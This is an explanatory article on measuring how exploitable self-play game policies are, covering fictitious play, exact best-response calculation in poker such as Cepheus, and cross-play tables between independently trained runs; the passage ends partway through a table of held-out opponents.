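# Measuring the exploitability of policies trained by self-play

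## What self-play is and why its own win rate shows little

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies of itself, either the current version or versions saved earlier in training. Early work on checkers used it more than half a century ago, and it later produced expert backgammon play and superhuman play at Go and chess. Researchers now also use it to train language models. In *GameSmith*, for example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both sides of small two-player text games drawn from a collection of 336 variants.

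Self-play is practical because the learner needs no human teacher or library of ready-made opponents, and its opponent improves at the same pace as it does. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that training against a much weaker fixed opponent soon stops producing a learning signal, because the learner wins nearly every game whatever it changes. The drawback of self-play is that the learner trains only against policies closely related to its own.

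### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Play rock half the time and paper half the time" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors. A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A *best response* is a policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. The best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper.

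A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random a third of the time. If one player switches to any other policy, they still win and lose equally often on average.

The *game value* is what the first player earns in a two-player zero-sum game when both sides play optimally. It is zero in rock-paper-scissors, but many games favour one seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed a value of about 0.67 for phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither player sees the other's marks and a win is worth 1. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the most the first player can be sure of earning equals the least the second player can hold them to, so such a value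 exists.

Phantom tic-tac-toe is also a game of *hidden information*, in which a player must act without seeing the whole position. Poker is another familiar example, but Go is not, because both players see every stone. Games with simultaneous moves also count, including rock-paper-scissors.

### The training loop

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï et al., 2020) describes the many versions of self-play as a single loop with a pool of saved policies, a sampling rule that draws opponents from the pool, and a gating rule that controls which policies enter and leave it.

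1. The learner starts as a network with random weights, and a copy of it goes into the pool.
2. The sampling rule draws an opponent from the pool.
3. The learner plays that opponent, whose weights stay frozen.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the learner's weights, so that actions which led to wins become more likely and actions which led to losses less likely.
5. The gating rule decides whether to save a copy of the adjusted learner and which old copies to delete. The loop returns to step 2.

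Most variants of self-play differ in how they choose opponents. Naive self-play always picks the current copy. Fictitious self-play picks evenly from all past versions, which guards against forgetting how to beat them but, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, spends many games on opponents too weak to learn from. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks more useful opponents more often. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes weightings including (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against a candidate opponent. With p = 2, the learner faces an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten.

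Real systems tend to train against a mix of opponents. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *PyTAG* (Balla, Long and colleagues, 2024), a much smaller project on tabletop games, kept the last ten checkpoints (saved copies) as opponents, added a new one every 100,000 steps, and chose the newest for half of the games. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, departed furthest from playing only against its latest version, because its pool also included agents that trained only to beat the current main agents, as *ApproxED* (2023) summarises.

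### Why the training win rate stays near 50%

In naive self-play, a policy plays against a copy of itself, and its overall win rate carries no information about its strength. Let u(A, B) be the average score of policy A against policy B. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both seats have the same options, u(A, B) = −u(B, A). Setting B = A gives u(A, A) = −u(A, A), so u(A, A) = 0 however well or badly A plays. If the game has no draws, a score of zero means winning half the time, so a network that moves at random and a perfect player both win 50% of games against their own copies.

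A seat advantage changes this only slightly. The player who moves first may win 60% of the time, but the other copy then wins 40%, and Li and colleagues note that the return averaged over both seats is "identically zero". Draws can make the self-play win rate fall as agents improve. In Balla and colleagues' tic-tac-toe runs, it fell to near zero because competent players draw.

Only games against opponents from outside its training can show how strong a policy is. A *held-out opponent* is one that played no part in training the tested policy, the fixed policy whose robustness is being measured. It might be a person, a search program or a network from another training run. An old checkpoint from the same run does not qualify if the learner trained against it or is a later version of it.

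An agent's win rate in self-play can differ greatly from its win rate against other opponents. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports a language-model agent that won nearly 50% of its games in self-play and 56.59% against an opponent moving at random. Against tree search, a program that simulates possible continuations before each move, it won 35.24%, and only 5.40% when the search ran more simulations. The self-play win rate alone does not show that the agent barely beat random play.

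Balla and colleagues saw something similar in the card game Sushi Go!. Their best two-player agent won 88% of its games against a program that looks one move ahead and 1% against tree search. Part of that gap may come from information rather than skill, since the search program in effect remembered every card it had seen, while the network saw only the current position. Even so, the agent's win rate against the one-move program would have been a poor predictor of its win rate against tree search.

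Training loss, the error that the learning algorithm minimises, measures how well a network fits its stored games, and a better fit does not necessarily mean stronger chess. For that reason, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports separate matches against the chess engine Stockfish at fixed search sizes, with each opening played twice, the second time with the colours reversed.

### Rock, paper, scissors, rock

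A learner that plays older versions of itself can at least score above 50%, but a string of wins over its predecessors doesn't always mean progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose that the learner begins by always playing rock, and that each new version is the best response to the one before.

| Version | Always plays | Against the previous version | Against the version before that | Against its own best response |
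|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | – | – | loses every game |
| 2 | paper | wins every game | – | loses every game |
| 3 | scissors | wins every game | loses every game | loses every game |
| 4 | rock | wins every game | loses every game | loses every game |

Version 4 is the same policy as version 1. Versions 2, 3 and 4 each won every game against the version before, but the learner has not improved. An opponent who knows which version is playing wins every game against any of them, so all four are as exploitable as a policy can be.

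This pattern, in which A beats B and B beats C yet C beats A, is called *non-transitivity*. Balduzzi and colleagues state that self-play assumes a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. Non-transitivity breaks this assumption. In a transitive game, where a single strength rating for each player determines the results, the assumption holds and self-play works well. They also prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between such agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, so a win over a predecessor could come from either part.

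Neural networks trained by self-play cycle in practice. Hernandez and colleagues trained networks on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, saved 100 checkpoints per run, and played the checkpoints against one another. Under naive self-play, each checkpoint tended to beat the one just before it, but its results against the rest swung between winning and losing. Training against the full history mostly fixed this. Training against only the more recent half did not, because the learner lost to policies that had just dropped out of that half. These results come from single runs on an unusually cyclic game, so they show that cycling happens but give little evidence of how often.

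*ShuttleArena* (2026) reports a milder result in simulated badminton, a game that involves more physical skill. Checkpoints trained against more varied opponents won most rallies against many of the earlier checkpoints that had trained against only the newest version.

### What fictitious play guarantees

The classical remedy is *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves, whereas the learner in the table responded only to the latest. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average play converges to equilibrium under this rule.

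*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors. Both players open with rock. Paper is the best answer to that record, so both play it for the next three rounds. The record is then mostly paper, so they switch to scissors for five rounds, then rock for seven, paper for nine, and so on. After nine rounds the count is 1 rock, 3 paper and 5 scissors, and an opponent playing the best answer to that mixture would net 2 points in 9 games. After 900 rounds the count is 280, 300 and 320, and the best answer nets 20 points in 900 games. After 90,000 rounds it nets 200 points in 90,000 games.

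In fictitious play, the players' moves never settle. Each player repeats one move for longer and longer runs before switching, so its latest move remains as easy to beat as ever. Only the average of its past moves is safe from exploitation. Even the average may not converge. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games with many equilibria, the average drifts among them forever. This does no harm, because any of those equilibria is safe to play.

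Training a large network departs from these conditions in several ways. Fictitious play needs a true best response at every step, which for a neural network means solving an entire reinforcement-learning problem each time, as Rudolph and colleagues observe. Practical self-play makes only a small adjustment at each step. The theorem is also about the average over the whole history, but a training run may keep only ten checkpoints or play mostly against the newest, and developers usually use the last network.

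The convergence guarantee is also restricted to two players with opposed interests. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley constructed a counterexample outside that class, a generalised rock-paper-scissors in which play cycles in runs that grow exponentially and the average never converges. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, confirmed this by running the game and found that random starting moves fix that example, but no general guarantee exists for games with more players or partly shared goals.

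Even where the theorem applies, it gives no useful limit on how many rounds convergence takes. In rock-paper-scissors, halving what a perfect opponent can win takes about four times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that this factor can be arbitrarily large in other games. One of their games, with 76 actions per player, needs roughly 256 times as many rounds for each halving.

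Self-play may still work without the guarantee. Rudolph and colleagues carried out 7,000 training runs on five hidden-information games and found that ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms in self-play, when carefully tuned, did at least as well as methods built on fictitious play. Those algorithms limit the size of each update and reward some randomness in the policy, which may be what keeps them from cycling through strategies. Four of the five games are variants of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex, so the result may not carry over to poker or StarCraft. Theory doesn't settle whether a particular network is exploitable, so that has to be measured.

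Over four days in April 2019, OpenAI Five played 7,257 public games against 3,193 teams of human volunteers. It won 99.4% of them, although the humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once. The 99.4% win rate is partial evidence of how well the policy does against opponents it never met. The 42 losses also raise the question of how much the worst possible opponent could win, which no win rate against volunteers can settle.

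## Exploitability: its definition and exact calculation

Exploitability measures how much a best response wins from a policy, averaged over the two seats. A best response is the strategy that wins the most against the policy, so no opponent can win more on average. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in games that aren't too large.

### The formulas

It is easiest to start from a more general quantity, *NashConv*. Take a set of policies π, one for each player, and let uᵢ(π) be player i's average payoff when everyone follows them. Now suppose that player i alone switches to a best response. NashConv is the sum, over all players, of what each would gain from such a switch:

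NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except player i. No term can be negative, because a player always has the option of keeping the current policy. The sum is zero exactly when nobody can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. With two players, exploitability is half of NashConv:

exploitability(π) = NashConv(π) / 2

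Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Always playing paper against it wins half the rounds and loses a fifth, a net gain of 0.3 a round. Always playing rock loses 0.1 a round and always playing scissors loses 0.2, so paper is the best response. If both players use this policy, each earns zero on average and could earn 0.3 by switching to paper. NashConv is then 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3.

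In a zero-sum game the two current payoffs add up to zero, so they drop out of the sum, and exploitability is the average of what a best response earns in each seat. The seat advantage also cancels, so the calculation doesn't require the game value, which is usually as hard to find as an optimal policy. In phantom tic-tac-toe, for example, where the game value is about 0.67, a policy might earn 0.50 moving first against a best response and lose 0.80 moving second. The best response then earns −0.50 in one seat and 0.80 in the other, an average of 0.15. The policy's shortfall from the game value is 0.17 in the first seat and 0.13 in the second, which gives the same average.

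Conventions differ between papers. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) starts from the shortfall against the game value, but the last step of its derivation drops a minus sign, so the printed formula gives a negative number. Rudolph and colleagues halve the sum in their main text but not in the appendix on their software. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check for a factor of two. In the form above, a higher number always means a more exploitable policy.

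### How the exact calculation works

Once the tested policy is fixed, its moves are chance events with known probabilities. The other player then faces a one-player problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the end of the game.

1. Put the tested policy in one seat and the best response, still to be found, in the other.
2. Walk down the tree of possible games. For each position, record the probability that the deal and the tested policy's own choices lead there.
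3. At the end of each game, multiply the payoff by that probability. Add up the results for all the positions that the responding player cannot tell apart.
4. Work back towards the start. Wherever the responding player must act, keep the action with the highest total. Wherever chance or the tested policy acts, add the branches together.
5. The number that reaches the start is the best response's payoff in that seat. Swap seats, repeat, and average the two.

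An *information state* is everything a player has seen so far. The third and fourth steps ensure that the best response picks one action for each information state. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, shows why this matters. Each player puts in one chip and is dealt a jack, a queen or a king. The first player may bet another chip, and the second then either calls by matching the bet or folds. Suppose the tested policy plays first, always bets with a king, and bluffs with a jack 20% of the time. The responding player holds the queen and faces a bet.

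| Hidden card | Weight | Payoff for calling | Payoff for folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Jack | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | +2 | −1 |
| Weighted total | | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Folding loses less, so the best response folds every queen. If the tested policy bluffed more than a third of the time, calling would be better. A carelessly written program might choose an action separately for each hidden card, calling against the jack and folding against the king. Its total would be −0.3, which no player could get without seeing the hidden card.

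The calculation needs only one pass through the game tree per seat and has no sampling error, because it uses no simulated games or random deals. However, it requires the tested policy's action probabilities at every information state.

### Limit hold'em: from ten years to a day

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. It has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, so visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues reorganised the best-response calculation so that it took about a day (*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, 2011).

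The main change was to walk through the game as a spectator sees it, with the bets and shared cards visible and the private cards hidden. At each of these public positions, the program handles all of a player's possible hands together, up to 1,326 of them, and looks up the tested policy's probabilities once for all of them. This alone made the calculation an estimated 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength at the end of a game, instead of comparing every pair, made that part 7.7 times faster. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as one shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5. The work was split into 24,570 independent pieces, which took 76 processor-days in total, or just over a day on 72 processors. The faster method gives the same answer as the slow one.

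Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g on average, giving up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Johanson and colleagues cite 50 mbb/g as what a strong professional hopes to win.

They then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of their developers. The least exploitable, Hyperborean, could lose 135 mbb/g to a best response. The most exploitable, Littlerock, could lose 422 mbb/g, more than half of what a player loses by folding every hand. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition, could lose 300 mbb/g. Hyperborean had lost to Rockhopper by only about 3 mbb/g in their matches, so the match results gave little sign that Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable.

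These figures are upper limits on what a real opponent would win. An opponent would need to know Hyperborean's whole policy in advance to win 135 mbb/g from it.

### When better training made the policy worse

None of these programs had trained on the full game. Their builders grouped similar hands to make a smaller game, solved it, and used the solution in real hold'em. They usually solved it with *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which resembles self-play. Two policies play each other repeatedly, and each shifts towards the actions that would have earned more. Their average play approaches an equilibrium of the smaller game.

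Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on two simplified games of the same size and measured the exploitability of the resulting policies in both the simplified games and real hold'em. Exploitability kept falling in the simplified games, but in real hold'em it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily for the rest of the run. They compared this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

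Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*. With one way of grouping hands, real exploitability fell to a low of 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes and then rose to 305. With the other, it fell to 241 within the first hour and then rose to 289. The training measure improved steadily throughout.

The same paper also tested where this exploitability came from. Its new method, CFR-BR, kept the tested policy inside the simplified game but let the training opponent use the full one, playing a best response in all but the opening part of the game. With the same two groupings of hands, exploitability dropped to about 93 and 61 mbb/g. The coarse grouping therefore accounts for less than a third of the original exploitability. Most of it came from training against an opponent restricted to the same simplified game.

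In the 2011 experiments, solving larger simplified games, built in the same way but with finer hand groupings, consistently lowered exploitability in real hold'em. Earlier work on toy games, however, had found cases where finer groupings raised it. Another result suggests that the simplified game itself was a poor target. A policy trained in a game that paid winners a 7% bonus was slightly less exploitable in real hold'em than one trained with the correct payoffs (261 against 267 mbb/g). The researchers suggested that the distorted payoffs may mask some of the errors caused by grouping hands.

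### A policy too close to perfect to beat in a lifetime

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of a 2015 *Science* article, ran a faster variant of CFR on the full game of limit hold'em instead of a simplified one. They merged only hands that were identical apart from suit. The run took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, equivalent to about 900 years on a single processor core. A best response could win only 0.986 mbb/g from the resulting policy, Cepheus.

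"Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" calls the game "essentially weakly solved", meaning that nobody could distinguish the policy from a perfect one in a lifetime of play. A person who played a perfect best response to Cepheus for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so one time in twenty, luck alone would raise the player's lifetime average by at least 1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 big blinds per hand, or about 1.05 mbb/g. An edge below roughly 1 mbb/g is therefore too small to show up reliably even over a lifetime.

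The two best-response calculations also bound the game value. Cepheus earns at least 87.7 mbb/g as dealer against any opponent, and in the other seat it holds any dealer to at most 89.7, so the game's value to the dealer lies between these two numbers. The width of that range, 2.0, is the policy's NashConv, which is twice its exploitability of 0.986, up to rounding.

With Cepheus as a nearly optimal opponent, Bowling and colleagues could compare what older programs lost to it with what they would lose to a best response. Each match covered two million hands, with every deal played twice and the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck.

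| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Cepheus won less than a tenth of what a best response could have won from most of these programs. It does not adjust to its opponent, so it profits only from mistakes the opponent makes in normal play. Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than the programs before it, yet it was by far the most exploitable in the table. Its builders had solved the simplified game in separate pieces, which allowed a finer grouping of hands but gave no guarantee about the strategy as a whole. Polaris 2008 narrowly beat professional players in a public match, even though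 a best response could have won 235 mbb/g from it, almost five times the professional's target.

### Where exact calculation stops

Limit hold'em, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, is close to the largest game in which anyone has calculated exploitability exactly. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has about 10¹⁶⁰, and Timbers and colleagues give a figure of around 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. The speed-ups that worked for limit hold'em cut the computation by a factor of tens of thousands, which is too little to matter in games this large. For these games, researchers instead calculate lower bounds on exploitability, either by searching for good replies or by training an opponent.

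The calculation needs the tested policy's action probabilities in every position, including those that almost never arise, so a slow policy can make it impractical even when the game is small enough. PsOpti4, a 2003 program for limit hold'em, acts so slowly that Bowling and colleagues could not practically compute its exploitability, although they could for newer programs in the same game.

Finding a policy with low exploitability in a large game is even harder. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that solvers built for this purpose typically fail to scale to games with complex combinations of actions or more than two players.

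### Testing ordinary self-play in five games

For years, most papers on hidden-information games either measured exploitability in tiny games or reported match results in large ones. The most popular tiny game, a simplified poker called Leduc hold'em, has only 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test the wrong skill, because a learner keeps revisiting the same few situations and must play each one almost perfectly, whereas a large game requires sound play in situations the learner has never met.

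They therefore wrote fast exact calculations for five medium-sized games.

| Game | Information states | Game value for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice (two five-sided dice each) | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

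In liar's dice, players bid on how many dice on the table show a given face, without seeing each other's dice. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of a board without seeing the opponent's stones. A player who tries to move onto an occupied cell picks another cell in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones. Losing the turn reduces the first player's advantage in Dark Hex from a certain win to 0.384.

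The software stores policies in a form about a thousand times smaller than the full game tree. It computes best responses for these games in 11 to 47 seconds, on a machine where the standard research library ran out of memory.

The researchers used these calculations to compare seven learning algorithms. Three were standard *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust a network's action probabilities to favour actions that earned more reward: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Three came from game theory. NFSP builds on fictitious play, and ESCHER builds on counterfactual regret minimisation. PSRO keeps a pool of policies and repeatedly adds a best response to the pool's equilibrium. The seventh, R-NaD, is a less standard policy-gradient method that modifies the game's rewards to steer learning towards equilibrium.

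For each algorithm in each game, the researchers first tried 50 random settings of its adjustable parameters, with three runs per setting, for 5,250 runs in total. They then trained each of the five best settings ten more times from new random starting points, which added 1,750 runs. The second round guards against picking a setting that did well in the first only by chance. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the project used more than 345,000 processor-hours.

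The three ordinary policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games and ESCHER in all five. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the median PSRO setting produced a policy with exploitability of 0.99, where 1 means that a best response wins every game. Head-to-head matches gave much the same ranking.

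One likely reason earlier studies found ordinary self-play so weak is the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards randomness. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Hidden-information games often require a player to mix actions unpredictably, and a learner with little incentive to do so can settle into a predictable pattern.

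The result is good evidence that self-play with ordinary algorithms can improve a policy even against the worst possible opponent, because exact exploitability does not depend on the training partner. It doesn't show that the policies were close to unexploitable. In a check on their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. A conventional solver, which stores a separate entry for every information state instead of training a network, reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in 512 rounds.

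Two flawed policies can score close to the game value against each other because neither exploits the other's flaws, so that score is not a reliable measure of their quality. In the solver results for abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, the two policies' payoff against each other after 512 rounds of exact fictitious play was 0.543, close to the true game value of 0.550, but a best response could still win 0.29 a game from them.

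Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established that their hypothesis is true. The ranking of algorithms varied even among these five games, four of which are close relatives. They tested only one version each of the methods based on fictitious play, PSRO and regret minimisation, although dozens of variants exist. The settings they sampled at random were fairly near each algorithm's defaults, so they may have missed good settings further away. When they trained each of PSRO's best responses for longer, its results got worse in the four games they report. Stopping at 10 million steps may favour algorithms that improve quickly, and preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point. They had also predicted the outcome before tuning the rival methods themselves, so they published every run and asked readers to scrutinise the tuning.

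### One losing line in chess

Timbers and colleagues raise an objection to exploitability in games like chess. Suppose a strong chess program always makes the same move in the same position, and one sequence of moves beats it when it plays White and another when it plays Black. A best response plays those sequences and wins every game. A program that resigns on its first move also loses every game to a best response, so both programs have the maximum exploitability, even though the strong one would beat nearly everyone.

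Poker is less prone to this because the cards are random. If a policy plays badly only with one rare combination of cards, its opponent must wait for that combination, and the mistake adds to exploitability in proportion to how often the combination comes up. Chess has no luck or hidden cards to keep an opponent from reaching a line that the program loses. A chess program could protect itself somewhat by choosing randomly among good moves, so that the opponent could not steer every game into the same losing line.

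Exploitability is therefore a sensible measure of quality in poker but a very crude one in chess or Go. A score of zero would still mean that nobody can beat the program on average, but we can learn little from any other score about how rare or well hidden the weakness is. Timbers and colleagues propose instead measuring how hard it is to find the losing line, for example by how much training an opponent needs.

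### Safe play and winning from weak opponents

A policy with low exploitability limits its losses, but other policies may win more from weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper wins every round against someone who always plays rock, while the equilibrium policy breaks even on average. But an opponent who notices that a player always plays paper can switch to scissors and win.

The same trade-off appeared among poker programs. PULPO had an exploitability of 399 mbb/g in 2010, the second worst of the seven programs measured, but it won that year's event for total winnings against the whole field. Its builders had deliberately accepted higher exploitability in return for better results against weak programs. The CFR-BR policies that Johanson and colleagues trained in 2012 were at most a third as exploitable as ordinary CFR policies of the same size, but they lost to those policies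 by about 17 to 26 mbb/g and did worse than them against a stronger program from the 2011 competition. An entrant trying to win would therefore have had reason to submit the more exploitable policy.

A policy with low exploitability can still be profitable when its opponents make enough mistakes. Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus online and analysed 821 visitors who had each played at least 500 hands. They ranked the visitors on half of each person's hands and measured Cepheus's winnings on the other half, so that the same lucky streak could not affect both. Cepheus won 225 mbb/g from the weakest fifth of visitors and 87 mbb/g from the strongest fifth.

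Some programs start from safe play and adapt to the opponent, to try to get the benefits of both. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm combine an equilibrium policy computed in advance with the opponent's observed habits, then play a best response to the result and keep updating it. How much a clever opponent could win from such a program depends on how far it moves from the equilibrium.

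Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a network to adapt to its opponent by itself, using a record of the earlier hands in a session. Its training opponents included past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. In Leduc hold'em it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from the flawed players, against about 0.5 for a similar program trained only by self-play. In Kuhn poker the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03. The ranking was the same against Leduc opponents that it had not trained against. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the network, it won roughly half as much, which means that much of the gain came from using the opponent's earlier play.

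Murgoci and colleagues also report that the network loses nothing extra against equilibrium opponents. That is weak evidence of safety, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to exploit mistakes. Measuring how much the network can lose by adapting would require an opponent that adapts to it, for instance by pretending to be weak and then changing style.

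## Matches against independently trained opponents

In games too large to calculate exploitability exactly, the easiest way to test a self-play policy is to match it with opponents from outside its training. Developers often have some already, because they train the same program several times to see how much the result depends on chance. *Cross-play* means matches between policies from these separate training runs. A policy that has adapted to the habits of its training partner should do worse against an unfamiliar opponent.

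### Building a cross-play table

The usual way to measure this is a table that compares partners who trained together with partners who did not, following a method from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

1. Train several runs with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and every later random choice.
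2. Freeze the final policies.
3. Seat a policy from one run as player 1 and a policy from another as player 2. Play a fixed number of games and record the average of the two players' combined score.
4. Repeat for every combination, including each run with itself, so that every pair of runs meets in both seats.

Here is an invented example with three runs of a game in which both players can score points.

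| Player 1 from | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| Run B | 24 | 28 | 15 |
| Run C | 20 | 22 | 32 |

The diagonal cells (30, 28 and 32) show partners that trained together, and the other six show strangers. Let D be the average of the diagonal and O the average of the rest. Lanctot and colleagues define the proportional loss as

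(D − O) / D

In the example, D is 30 and O is 20, so the loss is 10/30, or 33%. On average, a policy from one of these runs scores a third less with a partner from another run, even though that partner was trained in exactly the same way.

Runs B and C score 15 together when B's policy moves first and 22 when C's does, so a table with only one seating would mislead. The number of training runs also matters. Five runs give 20 cells that pair policies from different runs, but a single unusual run affects eight of them.

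### How much strangers lose

Lanctot and colleagues applied the measure to pairs of neural networks that learned together in small grid worlds. This differs slightly from ordinary self-play because the partner is a second network with its own weights, not a copy of the first. In laser tag, a player who hits the other twice with a beam earns a point and sends the other back to a starting position. In gathering, players collect apples for a point each. In pathfind, both players score once both have reached their destinations. Players see only the part of the map around them. Each cell of the table averages 100 games.

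The researchers also tested their own training method, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), which trains ten levels of policies at once. Level 0 moves at random, and each higher level learns against a mixture of policies from its own and lower levels.

| Game and map | Ordinary training: D | O | Loss | DCH: D | O | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
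| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

These figures are as printed. In the small3 row, the averages imply losses of about 61% and 13%, so at least one number in each half of the row is wrong. These errors do not change the pattern.

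On the small4 map, ordinary training produced policies that scored 20.15 with their own training partners and 5.71 with independently trained ones. DCH policies scored slightly less with their own partners (18.72) but nearly three times as much with independently trained ones. Choosing by training scores alone would have favored the less general method on two of the three laser tag maps. Most of the improvement on small4 came from the first few levels of DCH. The drop in score with independently trained partners was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

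A loss can also be low because of the game itself. Players gathering apples hardly need to respond to each other, which Lanctot and colleagues suggest is why the loss there is close to zero. A 0.3% loss in gathering is therefore little evidence that a policy copes well with unfamiliar opponents.

A high loss shows that policies depend on the partners they trained with, but it does not show which of two separately trained policies would win. A player who gets tagged loses time but no points, so two players can raise their combined score by trading tags. The researchers describe partners that trained together as coordinating and those that did not as miscoordinating.

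### Zero-sum games need a different reading

The proportional loss is undefined in a zero-sum game, because the players' combined score is zero in every cell and the formula divides zero by zero. Win rates do not help, because each win for one run is a loss for another. The win rates between independently trained runs therefore always average 50%, however badly some of the runs do. Lanctot and colleagues also give a version that averages each player's score separately, but in a zero-sum game, player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses by meeting independently trained opponents.

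The useful information is in the individual cells. Suppose that run A wins 52% of its games against run B and 20% against run C, with no draws. A's win rate in self-play is always 50%, so it doesn't reveal the weakness that C exploits. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, C averages 0.6 a game against A. A best response to A would average at least as much, so A's exploitability is at least 0.6.

A policy's worst result in its row of the table is a *lower bound* on its exploitability, so apart from sampling error, the true value can be higher but not lower. The row's average is less useful because good results against easy opponents can hide one bad matchup.

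### How independent is the opponent?

A held-out opponent can still have a lot in common with the tested policy. The table below lists opponents from least to most independent.

| Opponent | What it shares with the tested policy | Main weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints of the same run | Nearly everything, and the policy has often trained against them | Reveals forgetting and cycling, but little else |
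| Other seeds | Algorithm, network design, reward, training budget | Every run may have the same blind spot |
| Other algorithms | The way the program represents the game, and often self-play itself | One method may simply be stronger |
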